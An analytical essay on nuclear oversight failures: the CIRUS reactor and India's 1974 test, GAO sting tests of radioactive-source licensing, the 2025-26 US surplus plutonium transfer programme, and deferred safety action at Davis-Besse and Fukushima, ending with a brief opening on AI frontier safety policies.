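In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, later named CIRUS. The United States sold India about 20 tons of heavy water, which slows neutrons so the reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised Canada that it would use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and made a similar promise to the United States about the heavy water. Neither supplier obtained a right to inspect. The IAEA did not open until 1957, so there were no international inspectors in 1956.

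CIRUS started up in 1960, and four years later India opened a plant that could separate plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise.

That defence was easier to take seriously in 1974 than it is now. The United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and release natural gas, and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968 provided for such explosions. But the same devices could also be used as weapons. Canada had told India in 1971 that it would treat any nuclear explosion using Canadian-supplied material as a breach, and India had not accepted that interpretation.

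The suppliers had therefore made two mistakes. They had no way to check what India did with the plutonium, and they had accepted a promise so vague that even a perfect inspection might not have settled whether India had broken it. If an inspector had reported in 1965 that plutonium was going from the separation plant to a weapons laboratory, India could have replied that the laboratory was working on peaceful explosives.

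The IAEA did not exist in early 1956, so Canada could not have asked for its inspection then, but it could have waited or made later deliveries depend on inspection. It chose a quick agreement with a friendly country, for good diplomatic reasons. After the test, Canada cut off nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to require IAEA safeguards and physical protection for the exports they considered most sensitive. CIRUS kept running without international inspection until it closed in 2010.

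### Fake companies with real licences

GAO has also tested American controls on radioactive sources by trying to defeat them. These sources are sealed capsules of material such as caesium-137 or americium-241 that companies use in construction gauges, oil-well instruments and other devices. They cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The main worry is a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and leaves an area expensive or impossible to use for some time.

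The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. A category 3 source can permanently injure someone who handles it without protection. Category 2 begins at ten times the category 3 threshold, and a source of that strength can kill within days. To obtain sources like these, a company needs a licence from the NRC or from one of the many states that issue their own.

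In the first test, which GAO reported in 2007, investigators set up a fake company with a mailbox, a telephone and a fax machine. The NRC gave it a licence within 28 days without visiting it or meeting its staff. The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much they could buy, and suppliers agreed to sell them up to 45 gauges containing radioactive material. The investigators also applied to Maryland, which handles its own licensing, but withdrew the application after an official said the state would inspect the premises first.

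The NRC responded by telling its reviewers to stop assuming that unknown applicants were acting in good faith, and to visit or meet them before issuing a licence. It also built a national database of the most dangerous sources and an online system for sellers to verify a customer's licence. Sellers had to do this only for category 1 and 2 quantities.

In 2016 GAO reported on a second test, in which investigators set up three fake companies with rented premises. Officials visited all three and refused licences to two. At the third, a state official looked at an empty building and accepted the investigators' written and spoken assurances that they would install the safety and security equipment once they had the licence. Sellers then agreed to supply several category 3 quantities that together reached category 2, though no single purchase was large enough to require the stricter check.

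The visits plainly helped, since two of the three attempts failed. But the official who visited an empty building could not verify equipment that had not been installed, and instead asked for another assurance and left the actual safeguard until after the licence was issued.

The NRC improved its guidance and training, and in late 2021 its commissioners told the staff to draft a rule that would require unknown applicants to have their security equipment in place before being licensed and sellers to verify category 3 licences. In the third test, reported in July 2022, GAO's investigators forged licences instead of applying for them. Two suppliers accepted the forgeries and shipped category 3 quantities of radioactive material. The investigators refused the deliveries and had the material returned safely, but they could have bought enough to reach category 2. GAO urged the NRC to require verification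 immediately, and the NRC pointed to the rule it was already preparing.

These tests are too few to show how often a criminal would succeed, but they show that the NRC's first changes made the original trick harder and left other routes open. By 2022 the government's system for verifying licences had existed for about nine years, but sellers of category 3 sources still did not have to use it. The NRC learned of these gaps because somebody tried to get through them, and a review of its written procedures might never have revealed them.

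### From reactor fuel to burial, and back

The largest current plan to hand weapons-usable material to private companies covers surplus American plutonium. The Department of Energy has been trying to get rid of the plutonium since the 1990s and has changed its method more than once.

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of weapons plutonium. The U.S. Department of Energy planned to mix most of the American share with uranium to make mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel for ordinary power plants, in a new factory at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Building started in 2007. Two years earlier, in a small trial, Duke Energy had loaded four test assemblies into its Catawba plant in South Carolina. A French factory had made them from American weapons plutonium. Before the trial, the NRC reviewed Duke's security plans and excused the company from some of the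 usual requirements, over the objections of a local group that argued its case before a licensing board. The trial shows that a regulator can settle the security of a commercial site before the plutonium arrives, though the quantity was small.

By 2018 the factory's expected cost had passed $50 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review, and the first Trump administration cancelled it. According to Yurman's *Risks of DOE's Surplus Plutonium Program Assessed*, the Department never determined how many American utilities wanted the fuel, or whether it could deliver in time for their refuelling schedules.

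The Department began shipping large amounts of plutonium to Savannah River in 2002, before the factory was ready. South Carolina's governor objected, fearing that the state would be left with it. Congress promised the state payments if the government missed its deadlines. The government missed them, and in 2020 it settled the dispute by paying South Carolina $600 million and agreeing to remove the remaining 9.5 tons by 2037. The plutonium stayed under guard and nobody lost control of it, but the government had sent the state a hazardous material while relying on a removal plan that later failed.

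The replacement was "dilute and dispose", in which workers blend plutonium oxide with other powders that make it hard to recover, pack the mixture in drums, and bury it in salt at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico. The first material went there in 2022, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry* (2025). In 2024 the Department of Energy decided to treat up to 34 tons this way, at an estimated cost of about $20 billion.

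President Trump reversed that decision in May 2025 with Executive Order 14302, one of the four nuclear orders that also produced the reactor pilot programme. The order required the Department to stop diluting and burying surplus plutonium, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to process it into a form companies could make into fuel for advanced reactors. E&E News' *DOE chooses companies for possible use of plutonium to fuel nuclear reactors* reports that an internal memo in July recommended giving industry 25 tons.

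### The October 2025 request

On 21 October 2025 the Department invited applications to its Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program, which offered 19.7 tons of plutonium, most of it oxide. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts only about 7.1 tons of this as weapons-grade, though news reports and critics often describe all of it that way. The rest contains more of the isotopes that make a bomb harder to design and less predictable, but it can still be used in weapons and needs the same kind of protection.

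Companies had a month to apply. Reuters (2025) reported that the Department expected to begin announcing its choices by the end of December. The official notice, the Department of Energy's *Request for Applications* (2025), asked for detailed recycling and processing plans, with funding commitments and a schedule for using the plutonium. Yurman describes the other main conditions:

- Applicants had to submit plans for stabilising, packaging, transporting and storing the plutonium, for keeping it secure, and for disposing of the waste.
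- They needed a plan for qualifying the fuel, meaning the tests that show it will behave safely in a reactor.
- The reactors could be in the United States or, subject to export controls, in other countries.
- A company might have to pay a "cost recovery fee", though the Department did not say how it would calculate one.
- The Department would receive a free licence to use certain data and other intellectual property from the work.

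The companies also have to pay to design, build, run and eventually dismantle their processing plants. Yurman complains that the Department is getting difficult and hazardous research for free. But a company that goes bankrupt can't pay to dismantle its plant, so taxpayers may still bear the risk.

On 26 May 2026 the Department said it had chosen Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, Oklo, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear for "advanced negotiations", which began the next day. Its spokesperson would not tell S&P Global how much plutonium any company might receive, when deliveries might start or when the talks would end.

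Oklo is developing a small fast reactor and would work with Newcleo, a European company that plans both reactors and fuel factories. Flibe wants the plutonium for molten-salt reactors, whose fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. In a December 2025 paper quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, Standard Nuclear proposed sealing the plutonium inside tiny coated particles that can withstand very high temperatures. SHINE is among the companies receiving federal money for research on recycling spent fuel, according to Nuclear News' *DOE selects five companies to negotiate receipt of surplus U.S. plutonium* (2026).

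### What has to happen before plutonium moves

The Department has not reached final agreements to allocate plutonium to companies, and allocating it is a separate step from transferring it. In *Letting private companies use Cold War-era plutonium could set a dangerous precedent*, Nilsen reports that a spokesman, Ben Dietderich, said "no material would be transferred unless all federal safeguards are met". If the Department keeps to this, no company will receive plutonium before officials have accepted its protection.

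The Department's public statements list several requirements without fixing one order for them. These have to come before a transfer:

1. The Department reviews who owns and controls the company, including any foreign influence, and the people involved get security clearances.
2. The company submits detailed plans for handling, transporting, storing and protecting the plutonium.
3. The Department authorises the processing plant. Its general process for private nuclear facilities calls for a readiness review before the material arrives.
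4. The government and the company arrange a shipment under guard.

The commitments come before the security checks. The president stopped the burial programme before any company had applied. Applicants then had to show funding and a schedule. In March 2026 the Department announced that it would restart HB-Line, a plutonium-processing facility at Savannah River, to support the programme. Two months later it opened talks with the five companies, and an agreement on allocation would come next. Based on such an agreement, a company could raise money, hire staff and order equipment long before an official had tested its guards or alarms.

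One purpose of the programme is to attract private investment at this stage. The Department says it expects the programme to help companies "unlock the next level of private funding". Oklo's share price rose more than 4 percent on the day it announced its selection. The Department can still refuse a poor security plan, but an official who does so will disappoint investors as well as the White House. Justice Douglas had this pressure in mind in the Fermi 1 case, though here the refusal would come before plutonium reached the site.

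Some of the checks may also be weaker than they look. The Department of Energy's contracting rule, *Subpart 904.70—Facility Clearance*, bases clearance on a finding that satisfactory security measures are being carried out and a favourable decision on foreign ownership. This would be a fairly demanding check here, because it looks at measures in operation. But the Department is using a flexible contract called an "other transaction agreement", and it has not said publicly that the rule governs the programme. The ownership review will matter in any case, since Newcleo is European and might bring capital to the project.

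The Department's nuclear energy office, which runs the plutonium programme, has a new security order that gives officials five days to object to a site's plan. If the order applies to the plutonium plants, a plan could count as approved simply because no official objected in time. That would be careless even for uranium in a small test reactor, and very hard to defend for several tons of separated plutonium. The Department could settle this by stating that the plutonium plants need express written approval and a mock attack before the first delivery.

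According to Yurman, the government will also put any site that stores or processes the plutonium on a list of facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards. The listing allows the agency to inspect a site but does not require it to. Because the United States already has nuclear weapons, it accepts IAEA inspection voluntarily, and the agency inspects only a few of the listed American sites because it has little money to spare. Even regular inspections would cover only the accounting for the plutonium, and the Department would remain responsible for guarding it.

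### The case for using it

Oklo bases its argument on a real fuel shortage. Many new small reactors need uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, and American factories make very little of it. Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, calls lack of fuel one of the biggest obstacles to expanding nuclear power and describes the plutonium as a "bridge fuel" until enrichment catches up. Caroline DeWitte, Oklo's chief operating officer, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, that the plutonium is "ready now" and that the company only has to make it into fuel.

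The companies still need factories that can handle plutonium, and the fuel has to pass its qualification tests. Oklo has also arranged for the enrichment company Centrus to supply uranium fuel for up to five of its reactors, with deliveries due to start in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). To serve as a bridge until that uranium arrives, the plutonium fuel would need to be ready before 2029 or soon after.

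In October 2026 a federal research agency awarded grants for fuels containing plutonium and similar elements, including $7 million to Standard Nuclear and $6.8 million to Oklo. The agency hopes to cut the time needed to qualify such fuels from decades to less than seven years, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL to irradiate molten plutonium chloride fuel for ARPA-E* (2026). Oklo may be quicker, because American researchers spent years testing metal fuel containing plutonium in an earlier fast reactor. But if qualification takes close to seven years, new uranium plants could well be running first. Plutonium could still add to the fuel supply after that, but this is a weaker reason to hurry than providing fuel before those plants open.

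The companies also argue that, regardless of the shortage, the government is paying to bury material that could generate electricity. Standard Nuclear calls this a "profound economic paradox", because taxpayers have already paid to produce the plutonium and are now paying to destroy it. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, supports the halt to burial for similar reasons. Burning plutonium in a reactor also destroys some of it and makes the rest much less attractive to a thief, because the spent fuel is so radioactive. Burial dilutes the plutonium and puts it deep underground but doesn't destroy it.

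Stefano Buono, Newcleo's chief executive, says the MOX project failed because no private company was in charge and the fuel had essentially no customers. He wants to build a factory near the abandoned MOX factory. He may be right that a company would manage the work better, but the lack of customers weakens his own plan more than he suggests. No American reactor now operating was designed to run on plutonium fuel, and the new reactors that would buy it have not been built.

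### The case against

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has led the opposition in Congress. In a September 2025 letter, he and two House members asked the president to cancel the plan (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025). They asked what security the government would provide during transport and how it would ensure that companies stored the plutonium safely. They also worried that the government might take about 5 tons from reserve warhead parts that the military could need later. Markey wrote to the president again after the Department chose the five companies.

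Theft is the most serious danger. Roecker points out that getting the material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that ordinary uranium fuel would be enormously difficult to turn into one. Fresh plutonium fuel is a much better target. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear engineering at New York University, told Kovac that he was not convinced start-ups could store plutonium properly. The plutonium is now in government facilities in South Carolina, Texas and New Mexico that have heavily armed guards. Sending it to several companies would create more sites and shipments to defend, and bulk processing makes small losses harder to notice.

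Start-ups can hire good guards, and the government could require them to, as Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists roughly concedes. Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, quotes him as saying that the plan would worry him less if he could "trust the federal government to impose the right standards". He therefore objects mainly to the regulator. He has some grounds for this, because the Department recently rewrote its security rules. The Department could address his concern by publishing the standard it intends to apply, without the details that would help an attacker.

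Markey's second argument concerns precedent. He says that for five decades the United States has avoided the commercial use of plutonium and discouraged other countries from separating it, because any country that can separate plutonium is closer to a bomb. Clarke reports that Ernest Moniz, the former energy secretary, also warned that the new policy could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology useful for making them.

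The record is less consistent than Markey suggests. For most of the period between 2000 and 2018, the official American plan was to burn weapons plutonium in commercial reactors. But that plan was part of a disarmament agreement with Russia, and the government would have owned the factory. The new programme treats plutonium as a valuable fuel and accompanies a wider effort to recycle spent fuel. It is harder to tell another country that it has no need to separate plutonium when American companies are competing for it. It is hard to know how much this would influence foreign governments, which also have their own reasons for wanting or avoiding the technology.

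The September letter compares an estimated $49 billion for turning surplus plutonium into fuel with $20 billion for disposal, a gap it puts at $37 billion in today's money. The higher figure comes from the cancelled MOX project and its very expensive factory. The current programme involves less plutonium, different fuels and companies that are supposed to pay for their own plants. The old estimate is a good reason to be wary of optimistic forecasts, but it does not show what the new plan will cost or how much taxpayers will pay.

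Ross Matzkin-Bridger, also of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has a better economic argument. He told Yurman that the companies would have to build costly factories for a fairly short run of fuel, so they might never recover their investment. If a company gave up, the government could be left with a site like West Valley, the private reprocessing plant in New York State that closed in 1972 and left more than 600,000 gallons of highly radioactive liquid waste. The Department could reduce this risk by requiring each company to set aside clean-up money before it receives any plutonium.

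Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department made the selection, sat on Oklo's board until early 2025. The Department says he resigned, gave up his unvested shares, withdrew from matters specifically involving Oklo and had no part in the selection. These are the right steps, and no public evidence contradicts the Department's account. But the public has only the Department's word that the selection was fair, and has not seen how the five companies' security plans compare with those of the rejected applicants.

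### The demand for an environmental review

On 8 September 2026 a lawyer at the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to Wright and to the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department that manages weapons material. He represented two watchdog groups, Nuclear Watch New Mexico and Savannah River Site Watch, and people connected with the Savannah River area. His clients say federal environmental law requires the Department to publish a new study of the whole plutonium programme and let the public comment before the programme goes further.

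The public interest groups mainly argue that the Department has studied surplus plutonium repeatedly since 1996, with public comment each time, but changed course in 2025 without a new study. They asked for a reply within 30 days and said they would otherwise consider legal action. The threat is credible because an earlier lawsuit by the same lawyers and several of the same clients led to a nationwide study of producing plutonium warhead cores. According to the South Carolina Environmental Law Project's *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026), the clients had written to the agency five times before that lawsuit without getting an answer.

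The Department could reply that it has nothing definite to study yet, because it has not settled who will get how much plutonium or where it will go. This argument has some force, since a study of five unfinished proposals would involve a lot of guesswork. The groups answer that the important decision is the change from burial to fuel, and that a study published after the Department has signed contracts will come too late to affect it. The law supports their demand for a study before the decision, but winning in court may be difficult because the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to give agencies substantial deference over environmental reviews.

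Even a successful lawsuit would lead to only partial verification. A study would require the Department to compare the alternatives in public and estimate what an accident could do. The public version would probably include little about defences against theft, and the study would not include a mock attack to test whether the guards respond.

By November 2026 the Department had not announced a final agreement with any of the five companies or a date for a first delivery. It has also kept the option of returning some of the plutonium to the burial programme. The government still holds the material, and the Department can still require each company to pass a security test at its finished plant before shipping it any plutonium.

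## What happens when a known danger at a running reactor is left for later?

Once a nuclear plant is licensed and running, it keeps running until somebody stops it. At Davis-Besse in Ohio and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, engineers identified a danger and the people in charge kept the reactors going while they studied it. Nobody was hurt in Ohio, but three reactor cores melted in Japan.

### Cracks at Oconee

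The Davis-Besse nuclear plant is on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. Its reactor sits in a steel vessel of hot, highly pressurised water, closed at the top by a lid called the vessel head. The head was six inches (15 cm) of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the head and held the control rods, which slow or stop the chain reaction. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel.

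In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of its nozzles. A lengthwise crack usually just leaks, but one that goes all the way round can let the pressure blow the nozzle out of the head, leaving a hole through which the cooling water escapes. The NRC alerted operators in April (*Information Notice 2001-05*, 2001). In August it issued a bulletin asking operators of similar reactors about the condition of their nozzles (NRC, 2001).

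Twelve reactors already had cracks or seemed highly likely to develop them. The NRC proposed inspecting these reactors by 31 December 2001, which meant shutting them down. An operator could instead explain why its reactor would remain safe until a later inspection.

NRC staff had picked the end of the year to give operators five months to book scarce inspectors and equipment. The date didn't come from a calculation, which weakened the staff's position later, when the commissioners' assistants asked why a plant that was safe on 31 December would be unsafe on 5 January. The staff had no good answer, but any other date would have raised the same question. When a risk grows gradually, every deadline is somewhat arbitrary, but without one an operator can always ask for another week.

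By late November, Davis-Besse was the only one of the 12 that had not inspected, agreed to inspect by the end of the year, or obtained a short extension. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. It sent photographs of the head taken during earlier shutdowns, but the staff found them too poor to support its case. The other six operating reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked nozzles.

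### The draft shutdown order

Two investigations reconstructed what the NRC did next. The first is a December 2002 report by the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, which Arora (2013) reproduces in *Davis-Besse*. The second is GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

On 16 November 2001, the NRC's director of reactor regulation sent his superior a draft order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December. He wrote that without the inspections "adequate protection of the public health and safety cannot be assured". The NRC's lawyers had no objection, and the draft went to the commissioners on 21 November.

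Six days later, a senior NRC manager called the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, told him about the order, and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make it unnecessary. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, which it said was the earliest it could get new fuel. Until then, it would run the reactor at 598°F instead of 605°F to slow the cracking, and have an operator ready to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed.

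An NRC official later told GAO that he considered such measures "window dressing", since running the reactor slightly cooler for seven weeks would hardly affect the cracks. NRC staff did see real value in the operator, but FirstEnergy intended to give the job to someone who already had other duties. The NRC discovered this only after accepting the offer.

On 28 November, a dozen or more NRC staff met and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept FirstEnergy's offer or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then asked whether they thought a nozzle would blow out, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

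A person could vote for the order and still give that answer, because the draft order rested on FirstEnergy's failure to show that its reactor was safe, while the second vote was on whether the staff expected an accident. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. Two days after the vote, his staff told the commissioners' assistants that the plan did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the NRC's guidance.

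### Seven weeks of risk

The one principle the staff thought the plan met was that it would add little risk of damage to the reactor core. They estimated this risk by multiplying three numbers:

1. The chance that a nozzle would fail and let the coolant escape, about 0.02 per year.
2. The chance that such a leak would damage the core, 0.0027. FirstEnergy supplied this figure, which is low because emergency cooling would probably work.
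3. The length of the extension, seven weeks, or about 0.13 of a year.

The first two give 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500. Including the third gives roughly 7 in a million, though the NRC reported about 5 in a million.

The NRC's guidance generally rules out a change to a plant that increases the frequency of core damage by 1 in 100,000 per year or more. GAO found that the yearly figure was more than five times this limit. NRC (2004), the agency's reply to a draft of the audit, calls the yearly figure an intermediate step, since nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. Averaged over a year, the increase from the seven weeks fell in a middle band where the guidance allows a change after further analysis.

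The NRC is right that seven weeks of exposure carries less risk than a year. But judging an extension by the total risk over its length will make almost any short extension look acceptable, including the next one. The nozzles also roughly doubled the plant's estimated rate of core damage throughout the extension.

The inputs were a bigger problem. Three nuclear engineering professors who advised GAO pointed out that the staff had not estimated the uncertainty in their result. The professors thought it would have been large enough to make the figure of questionable value. The staff had also considered only nozzles breaking off, not the possibility that leaking acid was corroding the head itself.

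### The cavity

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February 2002. Workers cleared about 900 pounds (400 kg) of boric acid from the head and found cracked nozzles, much as the NRC had predicted. In March they found a cavity the size of a pineapple beside one of the nozzles. Acid had corroded through six inches of carbon steel, and only the stainless steel lining held back the water. The inspector general put the lining's thickness at about three-eighths of an inch (9.5 mm), while GAO reported less than a third of an inch.

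The lining was not designed to hold that pressure, and it had bulged and begun to crack. If it had given way, the plant would have depended on its backup cooling to prevent a meltdown. The NRC later made a preliminary and very uncertain estimate that the head would have lasted another 2 to 13 months. FirstEnergy had originally asked to run for six more weeks, which would have left a margin of about two weeks at the low end of that range.

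The corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years, and there were signs of it. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the containment building's air coolers 28 times. Filters in the radiation monitors clogged with acid and rust. But the leak that did the damage probably ran at about 0.025 gallons a minute. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from unknown sources, so the plant could stay within that limit while its reactor head corroded.

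The industry had considered this danger in 1993. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, it concluded that somebody would notice a nozzle leak before it did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. NRC staff thought at the time that better leak detection would be prudent, but the agency never required it. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, records that NRC management later acknowledged an "institutional failure" in its work at the plant during the April 2000 refuelling, when the rust was already visible.

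### Was the extension a mistake?

The inspector general concluded that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. He also found that the NRC informally required "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, although a lack of reasonable assurance was supposed to be enough. GAO called this a Catch-22, because the NRC could prove a leak only by inspecting the reactor head, and could inspect the head only by shutting the plant. In its 28 years, the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to close, after finding control room staff asleep in 1987.

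GAO objected to how the NRC reached the decision, though not necessarily to the decision itself, given what the NRC knew. The NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown, kept no record of key meetings, and took a year to write down its reasons. It rejected the recommendation to write such guidance, saying its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of cases.

In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, the agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), answered the inspector general on behalf of all the commissioners. He said that the staff had put safety first and that the draft order was only a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later date. He said the cracks had turned out as the staff predicted, and he called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the staff over corrosion they did not know about. He conceded only that the staff should have documented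 the decision sooner and made sure they understood what FirstEnergy was offering.

This is a good defence of the extension, and there are others. One NRC engineer believed the country had only two sets of the inspection equipment, so the plant might have sat idle for weeks waiting for one. A separate shutdown would have exposed inspectors to more radiation. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. In 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly given the agency false information about the reactor head, and agreed to pay $28 million.

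But the staff were right only about the cracks, the danger they were studying. Only an inspection could show whether anything else was wrong under the boric acid. NRC argues correctly that a December shutdown would have revealed the same corrosion, but it would have done so seven weeks earlier. Although the extension was a reasonable judgement about the nozzles, it was a poor one about the head because the staff had already rejected the only pictures they had of it.

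### A 15.7-metre wave

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant was originally designed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 in 2009. The four reactors wrecked in the accident were in buildings on ground 10 metres above the sea.

In July 2002 a Japanese government research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the deep trench off the country's north-east coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance of one somewhere in the whole zone at about 20 percent over 30 years. In 2006 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), told operators to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, and TEPCO's engineers concluded that they would have to account for the 2002 warning.

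A TEPCO subsidiary took a model of the earthquake that caused a deadly tsunami in 1896, moved it south to the waters off Fukushima, and calculated how high the tsunami would be at the plant. In March 2008 it reported a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, 10 metres above the design height and well above the ground the buildings stood on.

The engineers took this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, in June. They also had a rough estimate that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study what kind of earthquake the company should assume. TEPCO would use the society's existing method in the meantime and afterward build whatever protection the study showed was needed. One of the engineers later testified that he had expected approval for protective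 work and that the strength went out of him when he heard the decision.

The society was a natural choice, since its method had produced the 5.7-metre figure. But it was not very independent, because many members of its tsunami committee worked for power companies, which also paid for its research.

NISA did not learn of the 15.7-metre result until 7 March 2011, so it never approved keeping the plant open despite that result. But it accepted the delay by letting TEPCO submit an interim report on earthquakes and leave tsunamis for a final report, which then fell years behind schedule. In 2009 a geologist on NISA's review panel warned about an enormous tsunami that had struck the region in 869. TEPCO told NISA that such a wave might reach about 9 metres, enough to flood the plant's seawater pumps, but NISA set no deadline for protecting them.

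On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami up to about 15 metres high that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The flooding disabled nearly all the backup generators and the equipment that distributed their power, much of it in basements. Without cooling, the cores of three reactors melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

### In defence of Muto's decision

Muto had serious reasons to doubt the number. The research body had rated its own confidence in this part of its forecast as fairly low, seismologists disagreed about it, and the government's disaster planners had not adopted it. Most of the outside tsunami experts TEPCO's staff consulted did not object to the plan for further study. If Muto had ordered a sea wall that day, it would probably have been unfinished when the tsunami came. Even a finished wall might have failed, because the 2008 calculation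 put the highest water to the south, whereas the real tsunami also came in from the east. Japan's Supreme Court relied partly on this possibility in June 2022, when it ruled that the state did not owe evacuees compensation.

All of this supports asking for a study and hesitating to build the wall, but it does little to justify leaving the plant unchanged for more than two years. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare generators and batteries on higher ground for far less than a wall would have cost, and these measures would have helped against many kinds of flood.

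### A preventable disaster with nobody liable

In July 2012, an independent commission set up by the Japanese parliament reported that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power at the plant. Its chairman wrote that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The commission blamed the close relationship between regulators and industry more than the competence of any individual.

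Public prosecutors twice declined to charge Muto and two of his superiors, but a panel of citizens forced a trial for negligence causing death. The case concerned the deaths of 44 people, many of them hospital patients who died after being evacuated. A trial court acquitted all three defendants in 2019. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, a former vice-president, in March 2025. The third defendant, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the year before.

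Shareholders had meanwhile sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen, far more than they could afford. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, and the shareholders' lawyers said they would appeal.

The commission could ask whether anyone could have prevented the accident at any point after the early warnings, but the courts had to decide whether particular people had a legal duty to take a particular action. Protective work might not have been finished by March 2011, so the case against the executives came to depend on whether they should have shut down the reactors. In 2025, both courts held that the 2002 forecast was too weak a basis for a duty to shut them down.

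The higher standard of proof in criminal trials does not fully explain the outcome, since the civil case ended the same way. The choice of safety measure to consider seems to matter more. The district court that found the executives liable in 2022 had considered cheaper measures, and thought that waterproofing the buildings could have been done in time and might well have prevented the disaster.

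The commission and the 2025 courts can therefore both be right. Under the courts' reasoning, though, delay can make it harder to hold executives responsible. If they put off the cheap precautions for long enough, only a shutdown will be enough, and a shutdown takes much stronger evidence to justify.

### When further study becomes deferral

Asking for more study is less cautious than it looks, because the reactor keeps running while the experts work. At Fukushima, TEPCO could go on relying on a 5.7-metre tsunami estimate without anyone having to show that the 15.7-metre estimate was wrong. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's bulletin asked the operator to justify continued operation, but by the second vote the staff were looking for evidence that a nozzle would fail.

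The cost of stopping was also much easier to see than the harm from an accident. FirstEnergy knew it would lose revenue and might have to shut down twice within a few months. TEPCO had an estimate for the wall, and an earthquake in 2007 had already closed its largest plant and pushed the company into a loss. In both cases an accident was uncertain, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

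The Davis-Besse extension ended on a fixed date with an inspection that could test the NRC's judgment, and the inspection proved that judgment wrong. TEPCO, by contrast, expected an answer from the civil engineers in about 2012 but had not decided what result would make it stop the reactors, or what it would do if the answer came late.

A stop condition would have settled this in advance. TEPCO could have committed to waterproofing its generators by the end of 2009 unless the society had by then ruled out a wave above 10 metres, and to shutting the reactors if it missed that date. The society could still have taken as long as it needed to work on the science. The NRC's bulletin worked somewhat like this. Operators inspected 11 of the 12 most worrying reactors on time or with a short extension, and the threat of an order brought the Davis-Besse shutdown forward by six weeks.

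Another Japanese operator did act before the science was settled. Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai Daini plant further down the coast, raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was almost finished when the tsunami hit in March 2011. Water got through a gap and disabled one of the three pumps that cooled the emergency generators, but the other two kept running and the reactor cooled down safely.

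## What must AI developers show before they release a dangerous model?

A utility needs a licence to run a reactor, but neither the United States nor the European Union makes a developer get a licence before it releases an AI model. Most of what a developer has to show comes from a policy it wrote itself, usually called a frontier safety policy ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). The policies differ in detail but generally follow the same steps:

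1. Test what the model can do.
2. Compare the results with the policy's capability thresholds.
3. Apply the safeguards the policy demands at that threshold, and check that they work.
4. Decide whether to go ahead.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because a bomb-maker would still need fissile material.

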